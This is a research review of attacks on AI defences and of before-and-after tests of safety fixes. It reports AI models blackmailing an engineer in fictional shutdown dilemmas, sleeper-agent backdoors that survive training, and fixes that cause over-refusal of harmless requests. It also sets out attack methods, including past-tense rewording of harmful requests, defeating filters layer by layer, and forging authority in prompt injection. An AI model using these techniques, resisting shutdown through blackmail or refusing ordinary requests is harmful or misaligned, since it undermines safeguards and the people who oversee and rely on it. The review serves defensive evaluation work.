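The remaining two defences rely on a secret. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as the result of planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON and 95 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so secrecy lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

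These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
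| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard look equally perfect in the static column alone. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it, so some of its resistance may come from blocking nearly everything that looks unusual. The last column understates the effort needed, because it leaves out scenarios that the search never broke.

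The defences helped more with GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defence, 47 percent with Spotlighting and 49 percent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break this model too. This is plausible because they ran the search only once per scenario, and its results varied considerably between runs.

Taken together, people did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Only three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75 percent.

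The competition is a poor guide to how much each defence helped. MELON lowered the share of submissions that succeeded for five of the six models tested with it, in one case from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. But with PromptGuard the share rose for five of six models, and more than doubled for three of them. A filter that only removes suspicious text is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the rise more likely reflects differences in who took part in each challenge and what they had already learned.

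### Learning from failed attempts

An adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts than a static test, and extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ implies. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts. In their 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers every earlier attempt and reply, while the defender starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

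In the first round, attackers succeeded against 0 percent of Opus and GPT-5.4 defenders and 1 percent of Gemini defenders. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded against 7.9 percent of Opus, 9.5 percent of GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent of Gemini defenders, and these rates were still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract on the ICML page gives a slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0 percent.) Jain and colleagues then repeated three scenarios with attackers that had no memory but still got 15 tries. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none. The sample is small, but luck over many tries can't easily explain that difference.

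In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models. With full access to the models and the defences, they pushed the attack success rate above 50 percent in every case. To isolate the effect of adaptation, they also took two of the defences and compared attack text optimised against an undefended agent with text optimised against the defence itself. One of these defences rewords whatever the agent reads, to disrupt carefully tuned attacks. On Llama 3 8B, attacks on this defence succeeded 8 percent of the time with the first kind of text and 54 percent with the second. For the other defence, a filter that flags unnatural-looking text, the figures were 22 and 61 percent.

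A government test found a similar jump in attack success against a model that its developer had improved. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, studied the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how staff worked with AISI to develop new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and then tried them on another. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the best new one 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for. In a separate exercise with five malicious tasks, repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

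Anthropic's improvements may have had some value despite CAISI's 81 percent result. A successful tailored attack might have taken an afternoon to develop against the older model, while the newer one took a team of specialists. Finding out would require a record of the effort spent attacking each version.

The gap between static and adaptive results is often smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, with the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8 percent. The gap was only 11.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Recent leading models can also resist adaptive attacks for longer. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was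 both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the full budget. The same paper notes that few earlier adaptive attacks come with code that others can run, which makes it hard to tell whether models have improved or the attackers differ.

Jain and colleagues also tested a partial fix against attackers who could adapt to it. They added one paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In two scenarios that relied on forged authority, such as a fake update to a reviewer's score, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, the count stayed at 18 of 45. The added paragraph seems to have stopped the forged-authority attacks, at least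 for 15 rounds, but did not make the password any safer.

Attackers can move to another model more easily if their existing attacks work there. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67 percent of trials, but on a different model in only 12 percent. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also describes this asymmetry between stronger and weaker models. An attacker who has already broken a well-defended model may therefore be able to switch to a weaker one with little extra work, but one moving from a weaker model to a stronger one will usually need to find new attacks.

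### Defences that don't depend on wording

Most of the defences above rely on a model to judge whether text is dangerous, so an attacker can keep rewording it until the judgement changes. Limits on use don't have that weakness. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, compared a filter that looks for known attack phrases with a set of budget controls, which limit answer length, requests per second and the models a caller can use. Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced 300 reworded attacks that kept the original aim but avoided the giveaway words.

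The phrase filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract hidden system instructions. The budget controls showed no drop after an adjustment for the rate limit, as expected, because a limit on requests works the same way whatever the requests contain. But such a limit can't stop a single harmful answer that fits within it. The size of the filter's decline is weak evidence about commercial classifiers, because Maiorano's filter had only eight patterns and guarded small programs that imitated a chatbot. The rewording also didn't respond to feedback, so a persistent attacker could probably do better.

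*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets under nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it. Such a check works better for a password, which the developer can specify exactly, than for dangerous advice, which a model can phrase in endless ways.

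Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, such as CaMeL, which make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. In most of the chosen scenarios, a planted instruction could never have changed what such an agent did. The poor results for the 12 defences therefore don't extend to every possible design, although an agent that plans this way can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what an email says.

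These stricter designs need their own adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules that govern the agent's actions. The attacker may forge labels that record where text came from, or try to persuade the person who approves risky steps. The tester would record how often attacks succeed and how often the agent asks for approval, since people who face constant requests may stop reading them.

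### Breaking layers one at a time

Developers often respond to results like these by pointing out that commercial products use several layers of defence. In *STACK*, a study by FAR.AI and AISI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered defence. They placed one filter before an open model, Qwen3-14B, and another after it. They gave the defence an advantage by setting the filters to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. On a set of unambiguously harmful requests, the best version stopped every attack by a method that rephrases each request persuasively in 40 ways.

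McKenzie and colleagues then looked separately for text that would get past each filter, and combined what they found with the rephrased request. This attack succeeded on 71 percent of the same requests.

The attack worked because the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. In the earlier example, two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks independently. An attacker who sees only a refusal needs about 100 tries on average to get past both. One who knows which filter blocked each attempt can get past the first in about 10 tries, keep the part that worked, and spend about 10 more on the second. If the two parts don't interfere with each other, the total is only about 20, because the tries needed for each filter are added rather than multiplied.

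The extra text in the staged attack made the model's answers somewhat less useful, and the attack did worse than ordinary rephrasing did against the model with no filters. McKenzie and colleagues therefore describe the pipeline as partial protection. They recommend making all refusals look alike and take the same time, so that attackers can't tell which layer to target. They also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking individual components. At the time, Claude's programming interface showed which component had blocked a request.

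Hiding that information would not stop someone who practises on a copy. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on a pipeline with different filters and then used it against the original, where it succeeded 33 percent of the time. It needed only 40 tries per request against the original, which leaves far fewer attempts for monitoring to detect. However, they chose the best candidates by checking them against the target's filters separately, which a real attacker might be unable to do. They also expect this version to fail against filters that check an answer as the model writes it.

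The two attacks took 507 and 15 hours of computing on H100 chips, or about $1,500 and $45 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. These figures don't include the researchers' time or skill. The text that defeats the filters works across many requests, so an attacker would pay most of this only once.

### Whether a higher price is enough

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately did not study how hard it was. They assumed the attacker had plentiful computing power, as security researchers usually do, and argue that a defence that a cluster of chips can break in a day is not secure in the cryptographic sense. They warn against using their results to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. They mostly tested defences alone, although they write that combining several filters did not solve the problem.

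A defender can reply that few attackers are so determined. A fix that fails against a specialist who makes 800 attempts may still stop an amateur who makes ten, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

Their own figures lend the reply some support. MetaSecAlign is a retrained Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows what the training added. The training barely lowered the success rate, but it made successful attacks take two to six times as many tries. With no other defence, the search broke the original in 100 percent of scenarios and the retrained version in 96 percent, while the median number of tries rose from 14 to 37. The median also at least doubled with each of the seven added defences, and with MELON it rose from 13 to 77.

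The number of tries an attack needs matters less if the attacker can easily keep trying. Account bans can make 37 tries difficult for a jailbreaker, but someone planning a prompt injection can often test the attack on their own account, with their own emails, and send the victim only the version that works.

*TRACE* (2026) offers a simple way to report cost alongside success:

cost per success = average effort per request ÷ attack success rate

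Suppose an attacker makes an average of 20 tries per request on an unprotected model and succeeds on 80 percent of requests. Each success then takes an average of 25 tries. If a fix raises the average to 60 tries per request and lowers the success rate to 30 percent, each success takes 200 tries, eight times as many. *TRACE* uses this ratio as its index of a defence's robustness.

Metrics that account for attacker effort can still give it little weight. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successful attacks that take more steps, but in the setting used in its experiments, even the slowest success counts at least 80% as much as an immediate one. A defence that forced every attacker to use the whole step budget would therefore improve its score by at most a fifth.

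To measure how much effort a fix adds for attackers, a developer would have to run the same adaptive attacker with and without the fix, and record money and working hours as well as the number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) partly does this by giving competing attacks of the same type the same access and number of queries. The developer would also need to know how much money and time real attackers spend before they give up. The attackers in these experiments were programs, researchers or people competing for prizes, so their persistence is a poor guide to how long real attackers would continue. Account records could show how many suspected jailbreakers stop after a fix and how many return with another technique.

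## Before-and-after experiments on narrow training fixes

An adaptive test shows how well a defended model resists attacks, but isolating the fix's contribution requires comparing the model before and after the fix. That comparison needs three measurements. The success rate of the attack that prompted the fix shows whether the fix works at all. The success rates of other attacks show whether those attacks became harder, stayed the same or became easier. Refusals of ordinary requests show how much harm the fix itself does.

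Leaving out any of these can make a bad fix look good. A model that refused every request would score perfectly against all attacks. A model that refused only requests containing one particular phrase would stop the reported attack and inconvenience almost nobody, but attackers could get around it by changing the phrase.

### Training against one wording

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any drew a harmful answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1 percent of the requests when they were asked directly and 88 percent when they were reworded. With only one rewording per request, it answered 57 percent. With up to 20, the rate rose from 0 to 53 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and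 from 0 to 27 percent for Llama 3 8B.

Resistance to an older attack did not protect models against requests reworded in the past tense. The older attack adds a string of odd characters to the request. Strings tuned on another model worked on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent of requests to the newer GPT-4o. According to the same automated judge, past-tense wording worked on 47 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 percent to GPT-4o. R2D2, a research model that its developers trained specifically against the odd-character attack, answered 98 percent of the past-tense requests, as judged by GPT-4.

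Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of half the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the model on the other half. They mixed varying proportions of ordinary conversations into the training data so that the model would not learn to refuse everything, and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

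| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix also worked on harmful requests the model had not seen in training, as long as they used the same kind of wording. With only 50 test requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

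Training on the 5 percent mix stopped the attack, but the model then refused about seven times as many harmless requests as the original model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is and how much harm an answer could do. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics for every harmful request that someone rewords in this way. Moving from the 2 percent mix to the 5 percent mix would then block 160 more harmless requests and prevent 0.24 harmful answers, or about 670 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that many refusals if one harmful answer could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, but probably not if it only helped someone cheat in an exam.

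The experiment did not retest other attacks after the fix, so it can't show whether the model became more likely to refuse requests in general or only those in the past tense. The extra refusals suggest that some of the change went beyond the past tense. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation. Harmful training examples also contain harmless cues, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, which the model learns to associate with refusal. The model may then refuse a chemistry student's question because the question shares those cues with a poisoner's.

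*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports all three measurements for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training on jailbreak attempts cut the larger model's attack success rate from 11.5 percent to between 2.1 and 3.1 percent on one test set, and the rate fell below 1 percent on two others. But the model also refused more harmless prompts. Its refusal rate rose from 4.5 percent to between 32 and 36 percent for plain harmless prompts, and from about 21 percent to between 74 and 84 percent for harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Much of the fix's apparent generalisation was probably indiscriminate refusal of anything that looked like a jailbreak.

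### Later models and neighbouring wordings

The past-tense weakness persisted in later models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. The attack succeeded on 78 percent of requests, although the answers often contained less useful detail. A filter in front of the o1 models blocked 78 percent of direct requests on average, but only 27 percent of past-tense ones.

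*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with requests in English and Hausa about crimes such as local fraud schemes and making guns. Across the three models, direct requests succeeded 60 percent of the time and past-tense ones 84 percent. For GPT-5.1 in English, the past tense raised the rate from 38 to 83 percent. These rates aren't comparable with the 2024 results, because the high success rate of direct requests means that either the requests were milder or the answers were judged by a different standard. The increase from direct to past-tense requests is better evidence, and it suggests that developers had not closed the gap more than a year after Andriushchenko and Flammarion described it.

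Hajizadeh (2026) got a different result with a closely related wording in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*. The prompts asked models to treat a harmful outcome as having already happened and to reconstruct its causes as an investigator would. This worked on 58 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 52 percent to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini refused all 50 requests and gave the reconstruction framing as the reason.

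Hajizadeh then added one more turn, in which the user presented an answer GPT-4o had already given, criticized it, gave it a false low score, and asked for a better version. GPT-5.4-mini complied 48 percent of the time and GPT-5-mini 52 percent. The starting answer already contained harmful material, so these rates probably overstate what an attacker could get from the newer models alone. But they show that the models' resistance to the opening request didn't extend to the follow-up.

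Hajizadeh thinks the newer models refused because OpenAI had trained them for this framing. The models could also have become better at spotting disguised requests in general but happened to miss the follow-up. Distinguishing between these explanations would require OpenAI's training records or a version of the model without the relevant training.

Hajizadeh also retested past-tense wording on GPT-4o. With one attempt per request, the wording succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent in the 2024 study. The two experiments used different requests and judges, and OpenAI may have changed the model between them. A developer who compared a "before" rate from one paper with an "after" rate from another could mistake a difference this large for the effect of a patch.

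### Variants of an attack and new kinds of attack

A developer that can't anticipate every wording can try to learn quickly from the ones that get through. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known jailbreak strategies, assuming that the developer had caught one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful topics, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on these imitations and harmless conversations.

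The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6 percent on average across three target models. It cut the success rate of altered variants, such as a different cipher or the same trick with deliberate misspellings, by 93.6 percent. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would previously have worked, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 altered variants still got through.

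Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the caught examples, attacks of both kinds combined still succeeded about 12 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when they added the full set of imitations. A simpler method, which searched for telltale text patterns, also did well against familiar attacks, but its effectiveness dropped more against variants.

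Peng and colleagues describe the variants as "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike the training data, but each modified a strategy the classifier had been trained on. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the classifier would handle a seventh strategy. The researchers could have tested this by training on five strategies and attacking with the sixth. Their attackers also could not study the retrained classifier and respond to it, whereas outside testers have done this with successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

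The classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. But those requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that the researchers had screened to remove inappropriate content, so they included few of the borderline cases that the past-tense fix handled badly. The classifier had also been trained on other conversations from the same collection. A hospital or security firm would probably see more false positives.

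*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes what Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle for its small Phi-3 models. A separate red team attacked each candidate version, the developers turned its findings into new training examples, and the red team attacked again. After several rounds, the models gave an average of 75 percent fewer harmful answers to the red team's prompts. Because the red team's findings also shaped the training, this result is closer to a retest of known attacks than to a test of new ones.

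The cycle made a later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, resistant to common jailbreaks in four languages. But in all four, testers could still get it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech by using role-play over several turns.

Microsoft published refusal rates only for the finished Phi-3 models, so it is unknown whether the cycle made them refuse more harmless prompts. On a standard test, Phi-3-medium refused 79 percent of harmful prompts and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B refused slightly more harmful prompts, 81.5 percent, and only 2.4 percent of harmless ones. A model can therefore resist harmful prompts without refusing as many harmless ones as Phi-3-medium did, although the comparison doesn't show which part of Llama's training made the difference.

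A narrow fix can also make other attacks easier. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that break off partway, so that a model continuing them coherently produces something harmful. The researchers trained a model to refuse three kinds of incomplete prompt. Most of the kinds they left out of the training then succeeded more often. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in one artificial image task.

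### Fixes that change the test result more than the behaviour

In the experiments above, an attacker who tries another method can find what a fix missed. A fix can also teach a model to behave well under test conditions and badly elsewhere, which makes the developer's own measurements less reliable.

In an early example, summarised in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor. So did adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, plausibly because the search found similar prompts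 but not the real trigger, so the model could satisfy the training by ignoring the similar prompts. The work shows that a backdoor can survive a fix, but because the researchers planted the backdoors, it does not show how often one arises by accident.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem with three remedies for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The remedies were mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training the model on good behaviour afterwards, and using an "inoculation prompt", which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model connects it with the request rather than with its usual conduct. All three reduced misbehaviour on standard tests. But when a prompt resembled the original training material, the models misbehaved as broadly as models that had received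 no remedy. The remedies still reduced the overall rate of misbehaviour, so a developer could reasonably use them, but passing the standard tests did not show that the problem was gone.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tried to correct its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. These tests involve no attacker, but the question is still whether training against one failure prevents others.

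Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the assistant's ethical reasons to the examples lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent. Training on these look-alike dilemmas brought no such improvement on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. If Anthropic had relied on this training, it would have had a better test score but less ability to detect the remaining problem.

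A different set of examples improved behaviour in a wider range of situations. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant had no tools and no temptation of its own, so the examples were quite unlike the test. They achieved the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the separate audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent, barely below the original 22 percent.

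Training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. In one experiment, it reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later rounds of training.

Anthropic's released models are consistent with these results. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Anthropic also ran the audits itself, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

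Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. That seems right when the developer knows the problem is narrow. But a model that answers a dangerous question because past-tense wording makes it sound historical may have broader trouble recognising what a request is for, even though the past-tense problem looked narrow.

### How clean data can create a backdoor

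Developers often add harmless examples to training data to dilute the effect of bad ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which this strengthens the effect instead.

In their main experiment, they told the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the lists, none of which contained a word of German, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on them. The copy never answered in German. They then repeated the training with 100,000 more number lists, written by the ordinary model for users with other names. This time, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others. (A model can pass traits to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated text, an effect known as subliminal learning.)

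Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the original 5,000 examples, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training could connect German with either. It tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent feature, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation because ordinary conversation contains no number lists. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses the idea:

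L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the share of the trait that the copy shows when it sees the name. There are nₚ poisoned examples and n꜀ clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. Training tends to keep the copy close to the original model, and the constants a and c represent this tendency. They act as if the training data had another a examples with the task alone and c examples with the name alone, none of which show the trait.

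With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76 percent, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3 percent. The experiments followed the same pattern. The German answers disappeared when the researchers either replaced the clean number lists with general instructions or removed the names. However, the regression can't explain why another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

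The effect also appeared with inoculation prompts, a safety remedy. Clarke and colleagues used one while training Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt peaked at 15.7 percent during training, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5 percent. A developer who tested only the model trained solely on cheating examples, or who tested only under the normal prompt, would have found little wrong.

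The finding means that a developer can't clear a batch of training data by testing it alone, because its effect may depend on the other data in the mix. It doesn't mean that harmless data is generally dangerous. Earlier studies reviewed by Clarke and colleagues found that harmless data weakened poisoned data, made no difference or confined the bad behaviour to its trigger. The new effect required clean examples similar to the poisoned ones and a feature that appeared in every poisoned example but no clean one. Clarke and colleagues also constructed the poisoned data themselves, and tested only two small models and a small image classifier.

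### What small and older models can stand for

Training fixes generalized about as far as their examples varied. Training a model on refusals of harmful past-tense requests taught it to refuse new ones, and training a classifier on machine-written imitations of known attacks extended its protection to variants of those attacks. Of the fixes described here, Anthropic's training on advice and principles most clearly improved behavior in situations unlike the training examples. However, it targeted the model's own conduct, and there is no comparable result for jailbreaks by determined users.

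Most of these experiments used small or old models, because researchers can retrain them freely and cheaply. Whether the results apply to current models depends partly on why current models are harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes the progress mainly to developers' effort and investment, and reports no evidence yet that greater intelligence was the main cause. If so, a weakness found in an old model could persist in a much more capable one until somebody works on it, as the past-tense results for GPT-5.1 suggest. The old model's failure rate is much less likely to carry over. For example, reconstruction requests succeeded about half the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on GPT-5-mini.

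The side effects of a fix may also change with model size. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, refusals of plain harmless prompts rose to 44–55 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 32–36 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may separate harmful requests from harmless ones more easily, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, let alone extend it to models hundreds of times larger. Small models are therefore useful for finding how a fix can fail, but a developer has to repeat all three measurements on the model it intends to release to learn how often the fix fails and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

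## Red-teaming records: what repeated attacks and retests show

Some developers and outside testers attack finished products, with all their filters in place, and publish the results. These records are less controlled than laboratory experiments because the attackers, the product and the rules often change between rounds. The most useful records include the number of attempts and successes, the attackers' skill, the hours and money they spent, and how many kinds of request each successful attack worked on. They also describe what the developer changed and the results of attacks on the changed product.

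### Counting the hours that led nowhere

The time to a first success is easy to misread because most testers never succeed. Suppose ten testers attack the old version of a product and ten attack the new one, each for up to 40 hours. Eight succeed on the old version and two on the new one, and the successful testers take an average of 10 hours on both versions. The rest give up at 40 hours.

Including unsuccessful searches, the testers spent 160 hours on the version before the fix, or 20 hours per success, and 340 hours on the version after it, or 170 hours per success. Averaging only the successful searches would show no change.

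A record can also show whether a successful attack works on other products, and whether it or a close variant still works after the fix. Few published records are detailed enough for all of these measurements, but those for one safeguard come close.

### Constitutional Classifiers: the prototype

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A language model uses these rules to write many sample conversations, some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The original design had an input classifier and an output classifier, and the output classifier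 could stop an answer while the model was writing it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours based on usage logs (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

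However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. The test therefore showed that a filter could withstand months of attack, but not that it could do so while refusing few enough requests for users to accept it.

The programmer Simon Willison raised a different objection, that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports described such jailbreaks, which got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues reply that a novice would need reliable, detailed answers at every stage of a long process. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6 percent.

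That figure probably overstates the protection. The questions varied greatly in difficulty, with the hardest answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker might also find a missing step in a textbook. But the scores overstated how useful many of the partial successes were. The best-scoring attackers often beat the grading method rather than the filter, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

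One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then reduced the false positives and the computation required. According to the 2025 paper, a retrained version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too small a difference to be statistically significant. The success rate of machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86 to 4.4 percent.

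People did better than the machine-written attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants then succeeded, one with a method Anthropic judged universal and another with a method it called borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

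Anthropic counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. That is roughly 925 hours for each person who finished and 3,700 for the one clearly universal jailbreak. Since 339 is also the number who passed the first question, the count seems to leave out anyone who failed it. The true effort may therefore have been greater.

Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain them. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26 percent of its decisions.

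### The redesign and its results

Government testers had more access than the public did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them unprotected models, design documents and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found that a false claim of human review could get text past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised whole conversations. Anthropic restructured the system in response, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones open.

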